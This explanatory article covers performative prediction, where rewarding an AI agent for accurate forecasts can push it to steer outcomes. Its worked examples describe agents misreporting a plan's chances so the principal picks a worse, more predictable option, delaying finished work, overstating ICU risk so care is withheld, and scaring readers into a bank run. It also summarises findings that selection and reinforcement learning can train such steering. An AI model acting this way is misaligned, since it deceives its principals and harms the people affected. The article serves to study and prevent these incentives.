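# Do accuracy rewards push AI agents toward predictable but worse outcomes?

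## An agent that both forecasts and influences the result

An accuracy reward depends on how close a forecast comes to what later happens. Statisticians and economists have studied such rewards since the 1950s, mostly for forecasters who do not affect what they forecast, such as meteorologists. An artificial intelligence (AI) system often does affect the result, because it may also advise the people who can change it and do part of the work itself. It can then increase its reward either by forecasting better or by making the result easier to forecast, even if that makes the result worse.

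Suppose a company is writing a payroll program that it has promised to customers for 1 June. An AI system helps run the project. Each Monday it posts the probability that the program will ship on time. It also recommends which features to cut and which team should do what, and it writes and tests some of the code. The company is the principal, the person or body that wants a good outcome, sets the reward and acts on the forecast. The AI system is the agent, a term that also covers a human expert or manager who forecasts, advises or acts for a principal. An AI system's reward is the score that its developers train it to raise, or the score customers use to choose between systems.

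Companies have good reason to use AI for forecasting, because its forecasts are now about as accurate as those of skilled professionals. The same models also write software and carry out long tasks, so one system can easily do both the forecasting and the work.

In the closest recent comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) set ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus against a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, a bot stood first on 20 August and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

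ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records), shows similar results. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company with a stake in human forecasting, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated. The objection is fair for ForecastBench, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time. The objection does not apply to Wilson's result, because there people and bots competed in the same season.

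### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that determines the reward for a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If an agent forecasts an 80% chance that a payroll program will ship on time, its reward depends on that 80% and on whether the program does ship on time.

The quadratic rule, or Brier score, goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. The score is −(f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the agent forecasts a 0.8 probability that the program ships on time. It scores −(0.8 − 1)² = −0.04 if the program is on time and −(0.8 − 0)² = −0.64 if it is late.

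Under the logarithmic rule, the agent's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. An on-time release gives a score of ln 0.8, about −0.22, and a late one gives ln 0.2, about −1.61. An agent that gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier score never falls below −1. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, developers train large language models to predict text by minimising the negative of the logarithmic score.

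Zero is the best possible score under either formula. A principal who wants to avoid negative rewards can add a fixed amount to every score without changing the ranking of forecasts.

These formulas are useful because lying lowers the agent's expected score. Suppose the agent believes that the chance of an on-time release is 80%. Under the Brier rule, an honest report has an expected score of 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × (−0.64) = −0.16. Reporting 90% lowers the expected score to −0.17, and reporting 60% lowers it to −0.20. The reduction equals the square of the gap between report and belief. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is about −0.50 for an honest report and about −0.54 for a report of 90%.

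Let S(p, q) be the expected score of an agent that reports the probabilities p when the true probabilities are q. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if reporting q is the only way to reach the maximum. The Brier and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper.

All of this depends on the definition's assumption that q stays fixed while the agent considers different reports p. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event, and trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The condition on the principal matters for the payroll project, because the assumption fails if the company reads the agent's forecast on Monday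 and moves engineers in response on Tuesday, even if the agent never touches the code.

### Three routes of influence

The agent on the payroll project can change the release date through its published forecast, its advice and its own work. In their course notes *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, Shah and Steinhardt draw a related distinction between predictions that affect behaviour by carrying information and prediction markets that affect it by creating incentives to act.

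Suppose the agent publishes a 30% chance of an on-time release. Customers may then postpone their switch to the new program, the sales team may stop pressing for the date, and two good engineers may move to another project, all of which lower the chance further. Or the manager may get worried and bring in more testers, raising the chance to 60%. Either way, the forecast has changed the probability of the event it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. A forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

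There may be several fixed points, and some may be worse for people than others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out accurate. The expected Brier score of an accurate forecast, where higher is better, is −0.09 at 10%, −0.24 at 60% and −0.09 at 90%. An agent choosing among these three by score alone would avoid 60%, but would have no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank probably survives, to 90%, where it probably fails.

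A principal can ask for conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what would happen under each action it could take. Say the company can keep its present team, with a 50% chance of shipping on time, or hand the work to a contractor, with a 25% chance. It wants the program on time, so it will pick whichever plan the agent gives the higher chance. The figures come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson (2024) retells in abstract form in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

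If the agent is honest about both plans, the company keeps its team, and the agent's expected logarithmic score is ln 0.5, about −0.69. Suppose instead that the agent claims the present team has only a 20% chance but tells the truth about the contractor. The company then hires the contractor. The agent's forecast for the contractor is accurate, and its expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, about −0.56. The lie has raised the agent's expected score and halved the company's chance of shipping on time. Checking scores won't expose the lie, because the company never tried the plan the agent lied about.

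An agent that forecasts its own work can influence the result without anyone else reacting. In *Predicting Your Own Effort* (2012), Bacon, Chen and colleagues modelled a software worker who has information about how long a task will take and also controls how fast it goes. The worker cannot finish faster than best effort allows, but can always take longer, for instance by pretending a finished task is unfinished. They warn that a worker and a manager who both earn scores might agree to slow the work deliberately, because a completion time with less variance is easier to predict.

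Suppose that at full speed the payroll program takes either 20 or 40 days, with equal probability, and that the agent earns a fixed sum minus the squared error of its forecast in days. If the agent delivers the program as soon as it is finished, its best forecast is 30 days, which is wrong by 10 days in either case and brings a penalty of 100. The agent can avoid any penalty by forecasting 40 days and, if it finishes on day 20, withholding the program until day 40. The forecast is then always correct, but the company waits an average of ten days longer for its program.

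Firms have run forecasting schemes with this weakness among their own staff. In a prediction market, people trade bets on future events, and the prices serve as a forecast. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) describes one that Todd Proebsting, a researcher at Microsoft, set up in August 2004 on the release date of an internal software tool due that November. Participants, including members of the team writing the tool, each received $50 to wager on six possible bets, from "before November" to "later than February". A developer who bet on February had a small incentive to work slowly. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) makes the general point that an in-house market on whether a product will be released successfully may reward sabotage.

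### A stake in the result

Bacon and colleagues found a family of scoring rules that removes the gain from slowing down. Let x̂ be the forecast completion time and x′ the actual one. Their example has the form f(x′) + 2c·x′·x̂ − c·x̂², where c is a positive number. Because of the two terms in c, the agent scores best by forecasting the true average. The term f(x′) penalizes time steeply enough that finishing later lowers the total score, whatever the forecast was. These rules keep the accuracy reward and add a reward that depends on the result itself.

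Firms have long paid managers for results. A share entitles its holder to a fixed fraction of a firm's value, so pay rises and falls in proportion to that value. An option pays the amount by which a value exceeds a set threshold, and nothing if the value is below it. With a threshold of $10 million, the holder gets nothing at $9 million and profits from the extra $2 million at $12 million. A bonus is a payment, often a fixed sum, for meeting a target. A manager with a bonus for shipping by 1 June may earn no more by shipping in April, and may lose the whole sum by shipping on 2 June.

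How people respond to such pay depends partly on how risk-averse they are. A risk-averse person would rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing, even though both are worth the same on average. Shares, options and bonuses also differ in how much they encourage or discourage gambles, so a principal who replaces accuracy pay with one of them may end the delay but lead the agent to take too many risks, or too few.

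If the payroll project's agent were rewarded in proportion to the program's value, the ten idle days would reduce its reward. But the principal would have to specify that value. Hudson raises this difficulty about paying an expert in proportion to the principal's utility, since specifying the utility function is often hard in general environments. Much of the appeal of accuracy rewards is that they avoid this problem, because scoring accuracy requires only a forecast and an outcome. The company can check a release date against a calendar, while the value of a payroll program depends on its hidden bugs, the customers who leave two years later and the exhaustion of the people who built it.

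### What has to be settled

The cases above show that rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts can give it an incentive to steer the outcome, but they do not yet show how general that incentive is. Whether the incentive exists is a mathematical question that depends on the scoring rule and on what the agent can influence.

Whether training produces agents that act on the incentive is a separate, empirical question. Developers mostly train models by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce error on the training examples. These adjustments need not take into account how a forecast affects the world. Hudson suggests four ways steering could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Selection might favour steering, for instance when developers keep the best of several models or customers keep the best-scoring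 product. A model trained only on historical data might continue to optimise for accuracy in a setting where it has information that it can affect the outcome. Finally, developers might come to build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training.

Forecast errors are a poor guide to the size of the loss. In simulations of a simple setting, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was commonly off by more than 5 to 10%, yet the idle agent on the payroll project forecasts perfectly and still loses the company ten days. The loss depends on how much worse the predictable result is than the one the principal could have had. For most projects, the loss will be time or money. Hudson, citing earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, considers the worst case existential, since "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

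Rewarding the agent with a share of the result may work better than rewarding it for accuracy, but that depends on how well the principal can measure the result, how the agent responds to risk and whether the principal still gets usable forecasts.

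## Why predictable outcomes earn higher accuracy scores

Even the best possible forecast scores poorly when an event is hard to predict. For a fair coin toss, the best forecast is 50%, which earns a poor score whichever side comes up. An agent that can influence the events it forecasts can therefore raise its score by making them more predictable.

### The convexity argument

Let q be the true probability that the payroll program ships on time, and p the agent's forecast. Under the Brier rule, the agent's expected penalty is

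q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for a forecast p that differs from the true probability q, and an honest, well-informed agent reduces it to zero. The term q(1 − q) depends only on the event, so no forecast can reduce it. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5, and 0.09 when q is 0.9 or 0.1.

Suppose a software release has a 50% chance of being on time and the agent forecasts 60%. Its expected penalty is 0.26. Correcting the forecast would lower the penalty by 0.01. Moving the actual chance to either 90% or 10%, and forecasting that number, would lower it by 0.17. Since both moves improve the score equally, an agent that optimized only its score would pick whichever outcome was easier to bring about, which for software is usually failure.

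The better an agent already forecasts, the less it can gain by improving its forecasts. An agent with no forecasting error left can raise its score only by changing the event. The logarithmic rule has the same pattern, as the expected results of honest forecasts show:

| True probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 75% or 25% | 0.19 | −0.56 |
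| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| 100% or 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both columns follow from a general theorem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove a version of it in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, building on work by McCarthy and Savage. G(q) denotes the expected score of an agent that honestly reports q. Apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex and the scores come from the tangents to G. Strictly convex means that the curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points. For a yes-or-no event and a smooth G, the score for a report p is G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens and G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not, where G′ is the slope of G.

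For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in q, the true probability that the program is on time. For example, a Brier forecast of 80% scores −0.04 if the program is on time and −0.64 if it is late, so its expected score is −0.64 + 0.6q. Under a proper rule, the honest report has the highest line at the true probability. G therefore follows the upper edge of all these lines, which always curves upwards.

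The agent's expected score for an honest report, G, is a strictly convex function of the event's probability under any strictly proper rule, so it is highest at 0 or 1. From any probability strictly between 0 and 1, the agent can therefore raise its expected score by pushing the probability towards at least one of those ends. A principal could remove this incentive only by making G a flat line. But the tangents to G determine the score for each report, and they would then all be the same line. The agent would get the same score for every report strictly between 0 and 1, so it would have no incentive to choose the honest one.

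The slope of the line also gives the agent a stake in the outcome once it has posted a forecast. After a forecast of 80%, the agent's expected score rises by 0.006 points for each percentage point it adds to the chance of an on-time release, and after a forecast of 20%, it rises by the same amount for each percentage point the agent takes away.

Meteorologists have long faced a milder form of this problem. Gneiting and Raftery warn that when forecasters work on different sets of events, their scores depend on both their skill and how predictable the events were, since weather is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others. Atmospheric scientists correct for this with skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average for the date. But the usual skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are calculated from a proper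 scoring rule.

A simpler correction keeps the rule proper but still gives the agent an incentive to steer the outcome. Suppose the company rewards the agent by how much its Brier score improves on that of a fixed reference forecast r. An agent that honestly reports the true probability q then expects a reward of (q − r)², which grows as q moves away from r in either direction. If r is 0.6 because 60% of the company's past projects shipped on time, the agent would receive 0.16 for a release that was certain to be on time and 0.36 for one that was certain to be late.

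### Numbers and variance

Many forecasts are of quantities, such as a cost or a number of days. If the agent forecasts x̂ for a quantity X and pays a penalty equal to the squared error, its expected penalty is

Var(X) + (E[X] − x̂)²,

where E[X] is the average of X and Var(X) is its variance. The best forecast is the average, and the penalty that remains is exactly the variance. The payroll program that took either 20 or 40 days had a variance of 100, exactly the penalty that the agent escaped by holding the program back.

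An agent that earns its reward from squared error can make choices that risk aversion doesn't explain. Suppose the company can launch the program to new customers or only to existing ones. The wider launch would bring in sales of $2 million or $6 million, and the narrower one $0.9 million or $1.1 million, with equal odds in each case. Even the most risk-averse owner would choose the wider launch, because its worst result is better than the best result of the narrower one. The agent does better with the narrower launch because its expected score depends on the variance of sales, not the average. Measured in millions of dollars, the variance is 4 for the wider launch and 0.01 for the narrower one.

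Other ways of scoring numerical forecasts have the same effect. Weather forecasters, for example, use the continuous ranked probability score to judge a whole probability distribution for a quantity. Under this score, the expected penalty for an honest forecast is half the average distance between two independent draws of that quantity. This penalty is $1 million for the wider launch and $50,000 for the narrow one.

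### Choosing between actions

An agent that advises on a choice can earn a higher accuracy score without changing any event itself, by getting the principal to choose the action with the more predictable result. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the agent understated the present team's 50% chance of shipping on time, so the company hired the contractor, whose chance was 25%.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a principal that consults one agent and always takes the action whose forecast it prefers. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can both give the agent a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen action and ensure that the principal chooses its best action.

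A scoring rule is symmetric here if the score depends on the probabilities and not on what the outcomes are. An 80% forecast of an on-time release must earn the same score when the release is on time as an 80% forecast of a late release earns when it is late. The Brier and logarithmic rules are both symmetric, so a principal can use them without stating its preferences.

With two outcomes, the theorem follows from the shape of G. G is symmetric, so G(0.25) equals G(0.75). G is also strictly convex, so its value at their midpoint, G(0.5), is lower than both. Every symmetric, strictly proper rule therefore gives a higher expected score to an honest forecast about the contractor than to one about the team.

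The loss to the principal can be far larger than the agent's gain. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit with a type of patient whose risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a forecast under each option, the agent scores best by truthfully forecasting a 90% risk without extra care and falsely forecasting a higher risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the agent's expected logarithmic score is −0.33, compared with −0.50 if the patients had received the care. In the unit's records, the agent would look like a well-calibrated forecaster with very sick patients.

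If the principal follows an agent's recommendations, the agent can get a higher accuracy score by recommending a worse action and forecasting its result honestly. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers an agent that recommends an action and forecasts only the result of that action. The agent is scored by a version of the Brier rule, which takes twice the probability given to the actual outcome and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. If the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, an honest forecast for it scores 2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m. If another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, an honest forecast for that action scores 1. With ten possible outcomes for the best action, the agent scores ten times as much for recommending the bad one.

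Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that a scoring rule that keeps recommendations honest can strictly reward forecasts of only one feature of the outcome, the principal's expected utility.

### Where the incentive does no harm

The best action is often also the most predictable, and then the principal loses nothing. Well-tested software, for example, is both better and easier to forecast than untested software. With two actions and two outcomes, a symmetric, strictly proper rule gives the agent a higher expected score for the worse action exactly when the two chances of success add up to less than 100%. The chances for the team and the contractor add up to 75%, and the survival chances in the intensive care unit, 80% and 10%, add up to 90%. If the contractor's chance had been 60% and the team's 95%, the agent would have scored higher by steering the company to the team.

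Rewarding accuracy is therefore most dangerous for ambitious projects and very sick patients, where even the best option may well fail. The problem remains when an agent can only slightly change the odds. If an on-time release has a 60% chance, a small push towards success improves the agent's expected Brier score, but if the chance is 30%, the agent improves its score by making failure slightly more likely.

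A principal that knows which outcome it wants can also use an asymmetric scoring rule. The theorem on convexity allows G to increase over the whole range from 0 to 1. For example, G(p) = p² gives the Brier score plus one point if the program ships on time. Under this rule, an honest forecast scores 0.25 on average for the team and about 0.06 for the contractor, so the agent no longer has a reason to lie about the team. The bonus has to be large, because with a bonus of only 0.2 points, an agent on a project with a 30% chance would still gain by making an on-time release a little less likely.

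Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules that give agents no reason to take actions harmful to the principal. If there are two outcomes, the principal only has to say which is better, but if there are many, it has to say how much better each is than the others. Symmetric rules don't require this information, and a scheme that uses it starts to resemble giving the agent a share of the result.

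The size of the incentive also depends on how the principal lists the outcomes. Suppose a good plan is equally likely to finish the payroll program in any of the next ten weeks, and a bad plan is certain to finish it in the tenth. If the company asks which week the program will be ready, the good plan scores 0.1 on average under Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the Brier rule, and the bad plan scores 1. If the company asks only whether the program will be ready before the tenth week, the good plan averages 0.82 and the bad plan still scores 1. If it asks whether the program will be ready within ten weeks, both plans score 1, so the score gives the agent no reason to prefer either plan.

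Listing failures in more detail than successes breaks the tie between a likely success and an equally likely failure, even though the formula is still symmetric. If the company counts success as one outcome and ten equally likely causes of failure as separate outcomes, a plan with a 90% chance of success earns about 0.81 and a plan with a 90% chance of failure earns about 0.09. But an agent that could arrange one particular failure, and name it in advance, would earn the full 1.

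When an agent forecasts a quantity, the choice of units also affects which outcomes earn higher accuracy scores. If a business shrinks by half in every scenario, the variance of its sales in dollars falls to a quarter of what it was, so an agent that loses points for squared dollar errors scores better. An agent that forecasts the logarithm of sales gains nothing, because halving every figure lowers every logarithm by the same amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

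### The extreme case

Some researchers worry about how a very capable system would respond to this incentive. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, suggests that a forecasting system might develop "a taste for worlds that are easier to predict." Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones. Hudson's remark about dead humans comes from their paper, which gives no probability for such an outcome.

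The argument applies only if the model considers how its own forecasts change the world. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on historical data does not determine whether a model will do this. The model's forecasts never influenced those data, so training did not reward it for considering their influence. Training did not discourage this either, because the data contain no case in which a forecast should have changed the world but didn't.

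The model must also choose its forecasts to maximise accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible and say it would be dangerous, but they do not assume it of models in general. The model would not need to plan long-term, because even if it maximised the accuracy of each forecast separately, it would still gain from making that forecast's outcome more certain.

Finally, the forecasts must have enough influence, which in most versions of the argument comes from people acting on them. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people won't carry out a plan forecast to end in catastrophe, the model has an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to the people reading the forecast, and people are poor judges of complicated, distant futures. A forecast can also bring about a result that everyone dislikes. If a trusted model predicts a fall in share prices, each shareholder does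 better by selling, although shareholders as a group would prefer that nobody sold.

The argument also depends on what the system is forecasting. Killing people would make their behaviour easier to forecast, but it would hardly help with forecasting next week's rainfall. The possible gain may also be tiny. If an event is already 99% certain, making it completely certain would improve the expected Brier score by less than 0.01. Even that could motivate a system with no competing goal, but most systems would have easier ways to improve their scores. Convexity shows that the incentive favours predictable outcomes, but concluding that it would lead to human extinction requires further assumptions about the system's power and motives.

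*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such motives from forming by training a predictor on a fixed dataset and never adjusting it based on the consequences of its deployed forecasts. Such a predictor gets no direct reward for making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues prove that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous ones are rare to begin with and training does not happen to favour them. Under their conditions, developers also cannot select later models based on how earlier forecasts turned out after deployment. A company would break that condition if every quarter it switched to whichever forecasting system had scored best in use, even if it trained every candidate only on old data.

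## Forecasts that change their own outcomes, and when training teaches a model to use this

People act on forecasts, so an agent that only publishes them can still make an outcome more predictable. Whether a trained model learns to do this depends on how its developers train it and how they choose between models.

### How people react to forecasts

Some forecasts help cause the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Other forecasts prevent what they predict, as when a hospital model identifies patients who will soon be readmitted and the hospital gives them extra follow-up care that keeps them at home. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026)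 gives the example of a navigation system that picks the fastest route away from a concert. So many drivers take the route that it is no longer the fastest.

An accuracy reward can be higher for harmful forecasts than for helpful ones. If the mortality model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw treatment, the death counts as a correct forecast, even if the patient would have survived with treatment. The readmission model's score falls when follow-up care prevents a readmission it predicted.

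The bank-run example shows how an agent could exploit such reactions. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for how newspaper readers respond. If the newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at the three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting the formula into the Brier rule gives the expected penalties for these and for some inaccurate forecasts:

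| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after readers react | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Under the Brier rule, the agent does best by announcing that a run is certain, even though this forecast isn't a fixed point. The announcement frightens enough readers to raise the chance of a run to 94.6%, so it overstates the risk by 5.4 percentage points. The agent's penalty is still 0.036 lower than for an accurate forecast of 10%, because the outcome is more predictable, but the bank is more than nine times as likely to suffer a run.

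### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

The problem extends beyond the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with only one fixed point where the agent scores better by forecasting something else. They also prove that if people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, excluding forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

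This is because a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the penalty for error. The Brier penalty grows with the square of the error, while the actual probability moves roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. Suppose the newspaper's system raises its forecast from 90% to 91%. The actual chance of a run rises to about 90.6%. The error adds about 0.00001 to the agent's expected penalty, but the more predictable outcome reduces that penalty by about 0.005. An accurate forecast can get the best expected score only if a small change in it would not affect the outcome, or if it is at the probability where accurate forecasts have the highest expected penalty, which is 50% for the Brier rule.

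The same trade-off limits the error. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier rule, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by ten points never moves the actual chance by more than two points, the strength is 0.2. The error then cannot exceed ten points, because a forecast is at most 50 points from 50%.

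Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solves a simple case exactly, in which the probability of the event moves a fixed fraction of the way from its original value towards the forecast. Suppose that fraction is 0.2 and the payroll program originally has a 70% chance of shipping on time. The agent's best forecast is then 76.7%, which raises the actual chance to 71.3%. If the original chance is 30%, the best forecast is 23.3%, which lowers the actual chance to 28.7%. So the agent is too optimistic about a project that is likely to ship on time, which helps the company slightly, and too pessimistic about one that is likely to be late.

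Chan also lets the principal audit the forecaster and fine it for misreporting. If the expected fine equals the square of the misreport, the best forecast for the healthy project falls from 76.7% to 72.5%. In this model, larger fines bring the forecast closer to the truth, but under a strictly proper rule no fine makes honesty optimal unless the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. An auditor would also have to know the true probability, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

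The direction of the error depends on how people react. Voters may stay home if they read a forecast that their candidate is sure to win, which makes the election closer. Chan finds that when confident forecasts push the probability back towards 50% in this way, the agent does best by understating its confidence. A principal who does not know how the audience will react therefore cannot tell whether to adjust the published number up or down.

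To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes. They randomly generated 1,000 ways the probabilities could respond to the forecast and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The distance between that forecast and the actual probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10, and the middle half of the cases lay between 0.04 and 0.14. These are large errors for a perfectly informed forecaster. But the simulation assumed that the probabilities depended entirely on the forecast, far more than they do for most published forecasts.

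Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as the principal likes. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously with the forecast. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake on a forecast near two-thirds and a few cents on one near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that produces accurate forecasts leaves the agent preferring some fixed points to others. For a yes-or-no event, it will always favour either the highest or the lowest.

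### Optimal and stable forecasts

A forecast is performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. It maximises S(p, f(p)), where changing the forecast p also changes the probabilities f(p). A forecast p\* is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes that p\* produces. It maximises S(p, f(p\*)) over p, with the probabilities held fixed at f(p\*). Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f.

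A company can reach a stable forecast even if no agent tries to influence the outcome. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and each month sets its forecast to last month's actual rate of runs. If it starts at 50%, runs occur at 47.6% of the banks. It then publishes 47.6%, the rate falls to 44.6%, and the forecast eventually falls to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the rate is 71.8%, and the forecast eventually rises to 90%. The starting point alone determines the result, and any start above 60% eventually leads to runs at 90% of the banks.

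Researchers disagree about whether to aim for optimal or stable forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues say the optimal forecast is typically more desirable because it has the lowest error. They note that it is harder to find, since developers must learn how the world would respond to every model they might deploy, whereas repeated retraining usually finds a stable forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts, which are honest and have not been selected for making the world predictable. Stable forecasts are the better aim for a principal who cares about the outcome. In the bank example, the optimal forecast is the one that makes a run most likely, and a developer who searches for it is deliberately training a model to steer outcomes.

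Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients a mortality model expects to die, a model retrained on those patients will keep predicting that such patients die. Its predictions may be perfectly accurate and still lead to avoidable deaths every year, even if training gives the model no incentive to cause them.

Retraining can also mislead the developer about how good the model is. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that influence both the people in their data and the wider population. In the worst case, an app's existing users behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so the developer sees excellent accuracy but the model fails on new users. The paper proves a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

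### What training rewards

In ordinary gradient training, developers compare a model's forecast with what happened and adjust the model so that it would have scored slightly better on that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this calculation treats the outcome as given even when the forecast influenced it, so such training leads towards fixed points and does not directly push the model to steer outcomes.

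Suppose the newspaper's model forecasts a 90% chance of a run at each of 100 banks, and 90 of them suffer one. Each run pushes the forecast up a little, and each bank without a run pushes it down nine times as much. These changes cancel out, so the forecast stays at 90%. The calculation leaves out the fact that a forecast of 91% would have caused more runs and earned a better score.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use its forecast's effect on the outcome. The model tries various outputs, and training makes those that earned higher rewards more frequent. A forecast of 91% earns about 0.005 more than one of 90%, so training favours it. A forecast of 92% earns more still, and so on until the model forecasts a run with 100% probability. Oesterheld and colleagues name policy gradients and Q-learning as two common methods that work this way. Policy gradients raise the probability of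 outputs that scored well, while Q-learning estimates the score each possible output will earn and picks the output with the highest estimate.

Both methods need outcomes that the forecast can still affect. If developers score a model only on events that were over before it made its forecasts, steering earns nothing under any method:

| How developers train or choose a model | Scored on past events | Scored on events its forecasts can affect |
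|---|---|---|
| Gradient training that treats outcomes as given | Rewards accuracy | Leads towards fixed points |
| Reinforcement learning on the scores | Rewards accuracy | Rewards steering |
| Keeping the best-scoring of several models | Rewards accuracy | Can reward steering |

### Four routes to steering

Avoiding reinforcement learning on live scores does not rule out steering. It could still arise through the four routes Hudson lists: search, selection between models, generalisation after deployment, and training methods other than gradient descent.

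If a newspaper's system searches for the best-scoring forecast and its estimates account for readers' reactions, it will announce that a run is certain, even if developers trained every part of it on old data. Developers could have built in the search, or the model could have learned it in training. A system that only adjusted its forecast until it matched its own estimates would end up at a fixed point instead.

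Selection keeps the models that happen to make their outcomes more predictable, because they score better. This doesn't require any single model to learn that influencing outcomes improves its score.

A model that generalises from historical data will not necessarily steer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a more benign possibility, in which the model never considers the effects of its own forecasts and so settles on a fixed point.

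The route through other training methods is the hardest to assess, because it concerns methods that may not yet exist.

### Experiments on selection

The best experimental evidence concerns selection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a model that behaves well under ordinary training would start to influence its own data once they added a second layer of training. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the training method can pick up the behaviour.

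They used population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Between these rounds, each copy learns by ordinary gradient steps.

In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. However, if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other loses its variance in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. A model that does this accepts a worse score now for an easier task later. Models trained only by gradient descent almost never did this, but models trained with population-based training and the same scoring formula often did, especially in large populations with frequent rounds of selection.

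A second test used a game that each model plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers a model's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the models to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should never have cooperated, but population-based training again produced models that cooperated.

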